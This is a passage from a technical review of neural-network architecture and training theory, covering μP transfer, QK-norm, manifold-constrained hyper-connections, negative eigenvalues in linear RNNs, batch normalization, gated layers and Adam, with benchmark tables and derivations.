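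The alignment ratio measures how strongly a weight update acts on a layer's inputs relative to the update's size, divided by the same measure for the existing weights. According to μP, this ratio should grow as √n, where n is the layer's width. In Llama-style models, it did so only briefly before falling to about 1 at every width tested. After that, wide and narrow models need the same relative change in weights, but μP would make the change too small in wide models.

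One cause is that developers train on large batches. An update from a single token aligns perfectly with that token's input, but an update from a batch of B tokens also contains contributions from all the others. At width n, each of these is about √n times weaker than the token's own contribution, but their sum grows as √B, so the total interference is about √(B/n) times the token's own contribution. Kosson and colleagues used about a million tokens per batch, which makes this ratio about 23 at a width of 2,048. Early in training, the gradients of different tokens are similar enough to keep the update aligned, which is why μP's assumptions hold at first.

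Yet μP works in practice, and Kosson and colleagues attribute this to weight decay. AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is the weight-decay coefficient. This shrinkage eventually balances the growth from updates, and the relative change in weights per step is then proportional to √(ηλ). If a developer divides η by 16 and leaves λ alone, the relative changes become a quarter as large. If the developer also multiplies λ by 16, which researchers call independent weight decay, the relative changes are the same as without μP.

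In models of a billion parameters, learning rates transferred well with independent weight decay and poorly with the standard kind. μP's remaining effect is a gentler start to training, since the relative changes begin 16 times smaller and catch up as the weights settle. When Kosson and colleagues tested this by replacing μP with a slow exponential warm-up, learning rates again transferred well, although the warm-up could need tuning and μP was slightly more stable at high learning rates. A longer linear warm-up was not enough.

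μP is useful, but its original justification holds for only a small part of training. A developer who trusted the derivation for all of training would have kept standard weight decay and got poor transfer. The experiments cover only AdamW, and Kosson and colleagues expect optimizers such as Muon to behave differently.

### Attention scores that grow during training

Attention that starts out stable can also become unstable during training. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, both computed with learned weights, so doubling both sets of weights quadruples the score. Once one score is far above the rest, softmax gives nearly all the weight to a single token. The derivative of a softmax weight p with respect to its own score is p(1 − p), which is only about 0.001 when p is 0.999, so training can hardly undo this.

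Dehghani and colleagues ran into this instability while training a vision model with 22 billion parameters. Experiments at that size are expensive, so Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced the problem in small models by raising the learning rate. Without QK-norm, larger models diverged at lower learning rates. With it, a model of 1.2 billion parameters trained at a learning rate of 0.3, a thousand times the peak rate in the Tencent re-test. Their measurements also suggest that attention scores grow because queries and keys get longer, rather than because they point in more similar directions.

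QK-norm prevents this kind of growth by limiting the score. It normalizes each query and key to length √d, where d is the number of entries in each, so their dot product is at most d. The score is the dot product divided by √d, so it is at most √d, or 8 for d = 64, although the learned gains can raise this limit.

Wortsman and colleagues then tracked how the internal values of their models changed with size, extrapolated the trend, and predicted that a larger model would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained that model, it became unstable as predicted. They examined gradients in the same way and found a problem that few researchers had documented. Gradients shrink as models grow, until a small constant that AdamW adds to avoid dividing by zero is no longer negligible and makes the updates too small.

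Even with QK-norm, the final loss became more sensitive to the learning rate as models grew, and this sensitivity increased faster with added depth than with added width. Normalizing each head separately worked better than normalizing all heads together, and this choice later proved important under Muon. μP kept the best learning rate steady in these tests, but it did not lower the loss or remove the need for QK-norm.

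### Stabilizing hyper-connections

Hyper-connections are a case where researchers used theory to repair a modification. With n parallel residual vectors, called streams, the update is

xₗ₊₁ = Hₗxₗ + pₗᵀF(rₗxₗ)

Here xₗ is the stack of n streams, rₗ combines them into one input for the layer, pₗ distributes the layer's output among them, and the n × n matrix Hₗ mixes the streams. The model learns rₗ, pₗ and Hₗ.

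An ordinary residual connection carries a signal from an early layer to a late one unchanged. With hyper-connections, the signal gets multiplied by the mixing matrix of every layer on the way. Suppose there are two streams and each layer uses the matrix

| | From stream 1 | From stream 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To stream 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| To stream 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If each row sums to 1.1 and both streams start at 1, both hold 1.1 after one layer and 1.1⁶⁰, or about 300, after 60 layers. If the rows summed to 0.9, the signal would shrink to about 0.002 over the same 60 layers. The original design does not keep the sums close to 1.

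*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports this happening at DeepSeek in a mixture-of-experts model with 27 billion parameters. The loss suddenly rose around step 12,000, and the combined mixing matrices could amplify a signal up to about 3,000 times. An average gain of 14% per layer over 60 layers would be enough to produce that amplification.

Their solution was manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), which the company later used in *DeepSeek-V4*. Its mixing matrices are doubly stochastic, meaning that they have no negative entries and each row and column sums to 1. Each new stream is therefore a weighted average of the old ones and can't exceed the largest of them. The matrix also can't lengthen the signal as a whole. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen any vector. For a matrix without negative entries, this is at most the square root of the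 product of its largest row sum and largest column sum, which is 1 here. *cmHC* (2026), which presents a later variant, gives the same bound. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the bound holds at any depth.

To get such a matrix, the model exponentiates the entries to make them positive, then rescales the columns and rows in turn to sum to 1. Xie and colleagues stop after 20 rounds, so the sums are only approximately 1. The measured amplification reached about 1.6, compared with nearly 3,000 before. Yang and Gao (2026) say in *mHC-lite* that the remaining error in the sums can build up with depth. They avoid it by averaging permutation matrices, which only reorder the streams, because such averages are always exactly doubly stochastic. They report results at least as good as mHC's, with faster training.

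Under this constraint, repeated mixing preserves what the streams have in common but gradually removes their differences, unless the matrices stay close to the identity or the layers keep adding new differences. If the matrix in the example has 0.7 in place of 0.8, one mixing step leaves two streams holding 1 and 1 unchanged but shrinks streams holding 1 and −1 to 0.4 and −0.4. *oHC* (2026) proposes orthogonal matrices instead, which preserve the length of every signal.

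The proof also covers only the mixing matrices, not the weights in pₗ, which can be as large as 2 in mHC. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another language model, notes that values above 1 can repeatedly amplify the layers' outputs, and describes a modified design.

### What stability says about capability

Xie and colleagues trained three versions of the 27-billion-parameter model, with four streams in the two modified ones:

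| Benchmark | Baseline | Hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| HellaSwag | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| MATH | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 78.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |
| Average | 53.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 |

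The final loss with mHC was 0.021 below the baseline's. The advantage shrank only slightly between 3 and 27 billion parameters. Four streams would normally slow training considerably, because each layer reads about ten times as much residual data from memory. DeepSeek limited the extra training time to 6.7% by merging operations and recomputing some values instead of storing them.

The theory identified the product of the mixing matrices as the source of instability, and the constraint reduced the amplification about as much as predicted. But the unconstrained version, despite its instability, beat the baseline on all eight benchmarks and accounts for 3.6 of the 4.5 points that mHC gained on average. The stability argument does not imply that parallel streams would improve a model's reasoning, or by how much. Xie and colleagues learned which part of hyper-connections mattered most from an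 ablation, in which the mixing matrix alone gave 0.022 of the total 0.027 improvement in loss. They report a single score per model and benchmark, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 0.9 points between the two modified versions is due to chance.

μP has the same limit. *Tensor Programs V* points out that the best learning rate settles at a modest width, while the loss continues to improve as the model gets wider, and leaves the reason as an open puzzle. Tuning on small models is only worthwhile because of this difference. If a small model's loss settled as early as its best learning rate does, there would be no reason to train the large one. A developer can therefore learn from a 40-million-parameter model how to train one with 6.7 billion parameters, but not what the larger model will be able to do.

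## What theory proves about the computations an architecture can perform

Researchers who study expressivity use proofs, not training runs, to determine which computations an architecture can represent with some choice of weights. They show that an architecture can perform a task by constructing weights that do it, or that it can't by proving that every choice of weights fails. If the assumptions of an impossibility proof hold, more data or better tuning cannot get around it. A possibility proof is weaker evidence for a developer, because training may never find the weights.

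### Parity with a single number

The standard example is parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. One bit of memory is enough if it flips at every one. A recurrent model can do this with a single number h, which it multiplies at each step by a factor that depends on the current bit:

hₜ = a(xₜ)hₜ₋₁, with h₀ = 1

Let a(0) = 1, so that zeros change nothing. On the string 1, 0, 1, 1, two choices of a(1) give:

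| | Start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a(1) = −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| a(1) = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

With a factor of −1, h ends up negative, which correctly indicates an odd number of ones. This works for strings of any length. With a factor of 0.5, h shrinks and never changes sign. In exact arithmetic, a value of 0.125 would still indicate three ones, but computers round numbers, and in the 16-bit format FP16, h reaches zero after 25 ones and stays there.

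A model could also count the ones and check whether the total is odd. But as the total grows, the memory needs more digits, and the rest of the network has to learn a function that alternates forever.

### A theorem and the modification it suggested

Several designs meant as cheaper alternatives to transformers restrict this factor to the range from 0 to 1. They are linear recurrent networks, which update a memory H at each token:

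Hₜ = A(xₜ)Hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ)

The linear attention that MiniMax tried belongs to this family. Because the update is linear, a GPU can process many tokens at once. An LSTM's update is non-linear, so it can compute parity but is hard to parallelize.

In Mamba, a widely used linear recurrent design, A only rescales each entry of the memory by a factor between 0 and 1. DeltaNet uses A = I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length 1 and β is between 0 and 1. This matrix multiplies the part of the memory that lies along k by 1 − β and leaves the rest unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 1 − β and 1.

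Sarrof and colleagues traced Mamba's failure at parity to its lack of negative factors in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024). Grazzi, Siems and colleagues extended the result to designs like DeltaNet in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024). They proved that a linear recurrent network with finite precision and finitely many layers can solve parity at every length only if A has a negative or complex eigenvalue in at least one layer.

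The proof uses a string of ones, for which the memory depends on increasing powers of the same matrix. Each entry of the kth power is a sum of terms that behave like λᵏ times a polynomial in k, where λ is an eigenvalue of the matrix. If every eigenvalue is zero or positive, each entry eventually approaches a fixed value or grows past the largest number the format can hold. After rounding, the memory stops changing while the correct answer keeps alternating. The next layer then receives a constant input, so it fails for the same reason.

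The theorem suggests a small modification. In DeltaNet, the developer replaces β with 2β, so the eigenvalue becomes 1 − 2β and can be anywhere from −1 to 1. In Mamba, each factor s becomes 2s − 1. Neither change adds computation, and the matrix still can't increase the memory's norm, so the recurrence remains stable.

DeltaNet gains more from this than Mamba. With β = 1 and k = (1/√2, −1/√2), its new matrix swaps two numbers in memory, which is what a model needs to track objects that change places. Mamba's matrix can flip the signs of numbers but can't move them. Grazzi and colleagues also proved that counting modulo 3 requires complex eigenvalues, which a product of two reflections can have. With enough reflections in each product and enough layers, a network can recognize any regular language, meaning it can do any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do.

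They trained models on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on 40 to 256. These are the best of three runs, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Model | Eigenvalues | Parity | Modular arithmetic | With brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | – | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
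| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.26 |

Both predictions held. Negative eigenvalues let both designs solve parity, and they improved modular arithmetic much more in DeltaNet than in the other design. In another test, models tracked the order of five objects. When each step swapped at most two objects, the modified DeltaNet learned the task with one layer, while the original with five layers barely worked beyond its training length. When a step could rearrange all five, every model failed before length 30. This also fits the theory, because such a step can require four swaps and DeltaNet performs one per token. Given four tokens per step, a five-layer model handled about 50 steps.

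It is rare for a proof to suggest a modification this small and for experiments to confirm the predicted effect so clearly.

### What the theorem assumes about rounding

Grazzi and colleagues assumed that the computer multiplies all the matrices exactly and rounds only afterwards. Real hardware rounds along the way, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) shows that this can reverse the conclusion. With β = 1 and k = (−0.8, 0.6), the original DeltaNet matrix is

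| | From entry 1 | From entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To entry 1 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| To entry 2 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Suppose the memory holds (0.12, 0.15) and the computer rounds each product to two decimal places. The first entry becomes 0.04 + 0.07 = 0.11 and the second 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16. The next step turns (0.11, 0.16) back into (0.12, 0.15), so the memory alternates between the two states and can track parity, even though no eigenvalue is negative. In exact arithmetic, the memory would move to (0.1152, 0.1536) and stay there.

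So the theorem doesn't strictly rule out parity for the original DeltaNet on a real computer. Training would have to find weights whose rounding errors happen to make the computation work, which seems unlikely, and Grazzi and colleagues' unmodified models did no better than guessing. But the 2026 paper also reports results for Gated DeltaNet, a version whose memory can fade, trained without negative eigenvalues. It learned to track variables that repeatedly change by a given amount modulo some number, a task of the same general kind as parity, and succeeded on sequences of up to 64,000 updates after training on at most 256. Rounding may explain this, or these sequences may be easier than parity.

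### The limits of transformers and state-space models

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that state-space models such as S4 and Mamba, like transformers, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit of simple gates can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. This limit applies even though state-space models are recurrent and carry a memory from token to token, which might be expected to help them track changing situations better than transformers.

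Tracking five objects through arbitrary rearrangements is probably outside this class, though that depends on an unproved conjecture that most complexity theorists believe. Grazzi and colleagues say that following chess moves and evaluating code can be at least as hard. According to *M²RNN* (2026), the limit covers recurrent models whose matrix A is diagonal, as in Mamba, or doesn't depend on the input. It doesn't cover DeltaNet, because DeltaNet's matrix isn't diagonal and depends on the input.

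Parity is in TC⁰, so this result doesn't explain why Mamba fails at it. The two proofs assume different levels of precision. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal let the number of digits grow slowly with input length, which is enough for counting, while Grazzi and colleagues keep it fixed.

Precision matters even more for transformers, so a claim that they can't track state must specify both the precision and the kind of state update. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* compares four kinds of variable update: writing a value once, overwriting it, changing it by a given amount, and swapping it with another variable. With fixed precision throughout, a transformer can track only variables that never change after the first write. With more precision inside attention, it can also handle some overwriting. With precision that grows with input length and an idealized form of attention, it can handle everything except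 unrestricted swaps, assuming the conjecture is true.

These limits also apply to a single pass through the network. A transformer that writes a chain of thought can write down the running parity after each bit, so each step only has to combine the last parity with the next bit. Latent reasoning could give a model similar extra steps.

### Copying with a fixed-size memory

Transformers have the advantage when a task depends on exact recall. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, studied the simple task of repeating a random string. If a recurrent model's memory can be in S different states, the model can produce at most S different copies. There are Dᴸ strings of length L over an alphabet of D letters, so for a random string

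probability of error ≥ 1 − S/Dᴸ

Copying 300 random letters reliably therefore takes about 1,410 bits of memory, and the requirement grows in proportion to the length.

A transformer can reread its input. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that finds where the last n letters occurred before and outputs the letter that followed them. It fails only if some run of n letters occurs twice in the input. If the input is L random letters from an alphabet of D letters, the probability of this is below L²/Dⁿ. For 300 letters from a 26-letter alphabet and n = 5, that is less than 0.8%.

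They then trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters, and an LSTM with 40 million. To learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model. The LSTM didn't learn the task. In a second test, every model learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters. On longer strings, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually.

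The weakness also appears in models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues gave pretrained models a phone book and asked for one person's number. Transformers from the Pythia family did much better than Mamba models of similar size. The Mamba models had lower perplexity on general text, so choosing by perplexity would have favored the models that were worse at lookup.

### Whether models learn what they can represent

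The copying bound explains less of this gap than it seems to. In an example from Jelassi and colleagues, a memory of 1,000 32-bit numbers has 32,000 bits, enough in principle for about 6,800 random letters. The bound therefore allows a model with that much memory to copy a few hundred letters, but the Mamba models still failed soon after 50 letters. They probably had enough memory for the string but never learned a general way to store and read it.

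Negative eigenvalues are another example. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) presents a recurrent model whose formula allows them, but the trained model had none. Evidently, either they would have helped too little in predicting the training text, or that text made them too hard to learn.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* provides the most direct test because it compares models trained on the task itself with models trained on general text. Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues can represent all four kinds of update. A 275-million-parameter version trained on sequences of 8 to 256 updates learned swaps, the hardest kind, but its accuracy fell at around ten times the training length. Without negative eigenvalues, accuracy fell as soon as sequences were longer than those in training. The transformers did not fully learn swaps even at the training lengths.

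The paper then tested pretrained models, including a 7-billion-parameter hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet layers with negative eigenvalues. On swaps, with five possible answers, the hybrid did no better than guessing at any length. Its architecture can represent the task, and the much smaller model had learned a good deal of it from direct training, so the hybrid probably failed because of what it learned from its pretraining text.

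Large commercial models have trouble too. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did well when variables were only written or overwritten. When variables were incremented or swapped, the models' accuracy fell to chance once the inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Researchers can't use expressivity theory to determine how much of this failure is due to architecture, because the developers don't publish the models' designs.

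*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) reports more encouraging results from training models to predict the next token in records of Python sessions, which is closer to how language models normally learn. DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned to track the variables even when the records rarely showed their values, while transformers failed even when values appeared often. However, when updates are random or partly hidden, exact tracking requires a non-linear step that linear RNNs like DeltaNet lack.

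### Whether the ability improves language models

A model can also learn the new ability without getting better at predicting text. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet and Mamba on 100 billion tokens of web text, expecting negative eigenvalues to help with code and mathematics. DeltaNet's perplexity on both improved, at 340 million and at 1.3 billion parameters. Mamba's perplexity got worse on all four datasets they examined, although the same change had raised its accuracy on parity from chance to perfect.

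Average accuracy on six common benchmarks hardly moved:

| Model | Eigenvalues 0 to 1 | Eigenvalues −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 370 million parameters | 47.3 | 48.2 |
| DeltaNet, 340 million | 46.1 | 45.8 |
| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion | 53.1 | 52.4 |

Each model has only one score, so differences this small could be due to chance. Grazzi and colleagues suggest that the larger DeltaNet may need more than 100 billion tokens to benefit.

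In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this modification in a much larger model. They replaced three quarters of the attention layers in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with Gated DeltaNet layers that allow negative eigenvalues. They kept full attention in the rest, which helps with the recall problem that Jelassi and colleagues had found. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer training tokens and its MMLU score with 49% fewer. Since the two models trained at about the same speed, the compute multiplier is roughly 1.5 by the first measure and 2 by the second.

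This is good evidence for hybrids but little evidence about the effect of negative eigenvalues, because Merrill, Li and colleagues swapped whole layers and, at this scale, didn't train a second hybrid without the eigenvalue change. The gains also weren't where one would expect them from the theory. After pretraining on up to 6 trillion tokens, the hybrid was ahead on mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) and on multiple-choice questions, but behind on code (17.1 against 19.6). It took a narrow lead on code only after mid-training, a later stage on selected data, for which the team had also doubled the batch size.

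The long-text results also combine two changes, the new layers and the removal of the position encoding. On RULER, a set of retrieval tasks, the released hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. A version of the hybrid extended to long texts by Olmo 3's method scored 76.9, so less than half of the 14-point gain came with the new layers alone.

Merrill, Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious why the ability to solve certain formal problems should raise scores on benchmarks like MMLU, but they offer a mathematical argument that greater expressivity can make learning more efficient even on unrelated tasks. Comparing two hybrids that differ only in their eigenvalue range would test this more directly.

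According to Merrill, Li and colleagues, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 all use versions of Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues, even though allowing them adds no overhead. The change does add a little overhead in some other recurrent designs, such as Mamba-2, because their code takes logarithms of the factors to keep long products accurate, and a negative factor has no real logarithm.

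## Explanations of batch normalization, gated layers, Adam and Muon

Researchers got the idea of using negative eigenvalues from a proof, but more often they find a change that works and look for the reason afterwards. Batch normalization, gated layers, Adam and Muon became widely used while researchers were still arguing about why they worked, or had hardly begun to ask.

### Batch normalization

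Batch normalization rescales each activation using the other examples in the same training batch. If a unit has values x₁ to xₘ across a batch of m examples, with mean μ and variance σ², the layer computes

x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

yᵢ = γx̂ᵢ + β

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and the model learns γ and β. For example, if a unit has the values 2, 4, 4 and 6 across a batch of four examples, the mean is 4 and the variance is 2, so the normalized values are about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. After training, the network uses fixed averages of the mean and variance, so its output for one example no longer depends on the others in the batch.

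Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) reported that an image classifier with batch normalization matched the original's accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. They attributed this to less "internal covariate shift", the change in a layer's inputs as earlier layers are updated. Later layers have to readjust to these changes, so they should learn faster if normalization holds the mean and variance of their inputs steady.

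This explanation was plausible, but *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) notes that nobody had rigorously shown that the shift was the reason for the method's success. The normalization also doesn't hold the inputs completely steady, because γ and β change during training.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* by reintroducing the shift in layer inputs. They trained an image classifier with random noise added after each batch-normalization layer. The noise had a non-zero mean and a variance other than one, and its distribution changed at every step. This made each layer's inputs less stable than in a network without batch normalization, yet the noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization and much better than the one without. The same noise stopped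 the unnormalized network from training at all.

The experiment is strong evidence against the original account, though perhaps not conclusive. Each batch-normalization layer subtracts the mean of its inputs, so it probably removes part of the shift that the noise introduced one layer earlier.

Santurkar and colleagues therefore also measured the shift by computing each layer's gradient before and after updating the layers below it. They took the difference as a measure of how much the layer had to readjust. Batch normalization often increased this difference. In a 25-layer network without non-linearities, the unnormalized version had almost no shift, while with batch normalization the two gradients were almost uncorrelated. The normalized network still trained much better than the unnormalized one.

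### The smoothness account and its critics

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, meaning that the gradient changes less as the parameters move. An optimizer can then take larger steps before its gradient becomes inaccurate. When they moved along the gradient from points visited in training, the gradient changed far less in the network with batch normalization than in the one without it, by a factor of almost 100 early in training.

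They also proved a bound for a single layer. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to one unit's m activations, and ĝ the same gradient after adding batch normalization. Then

‖ĝ‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) (‖g‖² − (1·g)²/m − (x̂·g)²/m)

where 1 is a vector of ones. The two subtracted terms have a simple origin. Adding a constant to all m activations, or stretching them around their mean, doesn't change the normalized values, so the gradient has nothing in those two directions. The factor γ²/σ² could cancel the benefit if σ were small, but Santurkar and colleagues found that it tends to be large in practice.

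The bound compares two networks with identical weights. In training, though, the two networks move to different places, and there the smoothness account runs into trouble. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, studied sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. For a simple loss of ½ax², the sharpness is a and a gradient step with learning rate η gives

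x ← x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

If a is greater than 2/η, the factor is below −1 and x swings back and forth by growing amounts. At a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is a sharpness of 20. Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness of real networks keeps rising until it reaches this limit and then hovers just above it, while the loss continues to fall, though unevenly.

Cohen and colleagues found this both with and without batch normalization. At the same learning rate, both networks ended up at the same sharpness, so batch normalization did not make the loss any smoother along the training path. This result also fits one of Santurkar and colleagues' graphs, in which both networks hover around 20 at a learning rate of 0.1. In another experiment, Santurkar and colleagues found that the unnormalized network looked much less smooth, but they had measured smoothness over a distance 30 times the actual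 training step. At the actual step size, Cohen and colleagues found no difference.

Cohen and colleagues mostly used full-batch gradient descent on small image datasets. They accept that the longer-distance measurement may explain why batch normalization tolerates larger learning rates, but smoothness along the path can't explain why their normalized network also trained faster at every learning rate they tried.

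There are other possible explanations. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* suggests that the method helps by letting training adjust the length and direction of weight vectors separately. *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) describes earlier work in which a few activations in deep layers grew uncontrollably without batch normalization. Textbooks also disagree. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still teaches the covariate-shift account. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calls the covariate-shift and smoothness accounts complementary and smoothness the more directly testable, but doesn't mention that one of the most direct tests went against smoothness.

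### Gated feed-forward layers

The gated linear units that did well in Narang and colleagues' re-test multiply the feed-forward layer's activations by a second projection of the input. The most popular version, SwiGLU, is

FFN(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊙ xV)W₂, with Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Swish maps very negative entries of xW to nearly zero, which blocks the matching entries of xV, and leaves large positive entries of xW almost unchanged.

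Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared such layers in an encoder-decoder transformer. A gated layer has three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the hidden width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep parameters and computation equal. These are some of the losses on held-out text:

| Feed-forward layer | Loss after 65,536 steps | Loss after 524,288 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no gate (baseline) | 1.997 | 1.677 |
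| Swish, no gate | 1.994 | 1.683 |
| Gate without an activation function | 1.960 | 1.648 |
| SwiGLU | 1.944 | 1.636 |
| GeGLU | 1.942 | 1.633 |

Shazeer trained four models of each kind for the shorter period, and their standard deviations were at most 0.010, so the gains are much larger than the variation between runs. After full training, Swish without a gate was no better than the baseline, but a gate with no activation function was clearly better, so the benefit evidently comes mostly from the gate's multiplication.

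Shazeer had no idea why, and credited "divine benevolence". Developers adopted SwiGLU widely all the same.

Six years later, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, offered a mathematical explanation. They start from the neural tangent kernel K(x, x′), which measures how much a small training step on the input x′ changes the model's output for x. With n training examples this gives an n × n matrix. Its condition number κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, and in the simplified setting they study, the loss after t steps is at most

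(1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × initial loss

so a smaller κ guarantees faster training. For a two-layer network, they show that adding a gate changes the kernel to approximately

K(x, x′) × (x·x′)/d

where d is the number of entries in x. If the inputs are random with entries of variance 1, the extra factor is about 1 when x and x′ are the same example, and close to 0 when they are different. Training on one example then interferes less with the others.

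If K for two examples is 1 on the diagonal and 0.6 off it, its eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, so κ is 4 and the bound guarantees a hundredfold drop in loss after about 16 steps. An extra factor of 0.2 lowers the off-diagonal entry to 0.12 and κ to 1.27, and the bound then guarantees the same drop after three steps. Lyu and colleagues prove that, for many random examples, κ grows in proportion to n/d without a gate and to n/d² with one.

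They then checked whether gates also reduce the gap between training loss and test loss. In image classifiers and GPT-2, models with the same training loss had about the same gap with or without gates, so the benefit seems to come from faster optimization. Shazeer's results fit this loosely, since SwiGLU's lead shrank from 0.053 to 0.041 during training.

This explanation has a testable consequence, but it covers only two-layer networks with random inputs and weights that hardly change during training. The feed-forward layers in a language model are part of a deep transformer and receive inputs that are far from random, so the theory can't predict how much a gate will help.

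### Gated attention and attention sinks

Experiments can sometimes isolate a cause without such a theory. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, worked mostly at Alibaba and tested more than 30 ways of adding gates to attention. The best one multiplies each head's output Y by a gate computed from the current token's vector X:

Y′ = Y ⊙ sigmoid(XW)

In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens, adding the gate lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761 and raised the MMLU score from 58.8 to 60.8. The extra parameters don't explain the improvement. Adding four experts instead, with 400 million parameters, lowered perplexity only to 5.964, while a version of the gate with a single value per head added 1.6 million parameters and lowered perplexity to 5.792.

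Qiu and colleagues suspected two causes. The first is that the gate adds non-linearity. An attention head multiplies token vectors by a value matrix, averages them, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. Nothing non-linear acts on the values between the two matrices, so they work like a single matrix of limited rank. If this is the problem, a non-linear step between them should help and one after them should not. A gate after the output matrix left perplexity at 6.017, while normalizing each head's result before that matrix, which adds almost no parameters, lowered it to 5.847. But a simple activation function in the same place only lowered it to 5.975 and hardly changed the benchmark scores, so non-linearity can't be the whole explanation.

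The second suspected cause is sparsity. Most of the learned gate values are close to zero, so the gate can discard whatever is irrelevant to the current token. To test this, the team trained variants with less selective gates:

| Variant | Perplexity | Average gate value | Attention on first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | – | 46.7% |
| Separate gate for each head | 5.761 | 0.12 | 4.8% |
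| Same gate for all heads | 5.801 | 0.27 | 30.1% |
| Gate on the values | 5.820 | 0.22 | 29.7% |
| Gate that ignores the input | 5.917 | 0.34 | 36.4% |
| Gate limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 5.900 | 0.65 | 45.1% |

Less selective gates helped less, as predicted. But the last variant doesn't completely separate the two causes, because restricting the gate's range also makes it less non-linear. Qiu and colleagues report one result per variant, so small differences, such as 5.801 versus 5.820, may be due to chance.

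The last column concerns attention sinks, the large weights on an irrelevant first token that Softpick was also meant to prevent. A gate lets a head with nothing relevant to attend to shrink its output instead, and the sink almost disappears. Qiu and colleagues write that gating the values does not reduce attention to the first token, but in their own figures it falls from 46.7% to 29.7%. They are still right that sinks don't require huge activations, since the largest activations in that variant fell from about 1,050 to 125 while a good part of the sink remained.

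The gate also made training more stable. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, doubling the learning rate worsened perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20 in the baseline but only from 7.29 to 7.33 in the gated model.

Gating had a large effect on texts longer than those used in training. At 32,000 tokens, the length used in the last stage of training, the gated model and the baseline scored about the same on RULER. After the team stretched the position encoding to cover 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the baseline 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suspect that attention sinks adapt badly to the stretched encoding, but acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation.

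### Why Adam beats gradient descent

Plain gradient descent subtracts the gradient g, multiplied by the learning rate η, from each weight w. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here m̂ and v̂ are m and v corrected for starting at zero, and β₁ and β₂ set how quickly the influence of old gradients decays. If a weight's gradient stays constant, m̂/√v̂ is 1 or −1, so the weight moves by η whether the gradient is 10 or 0.001. Adam then behaves like sign descent, which uses only the gradient's sign.

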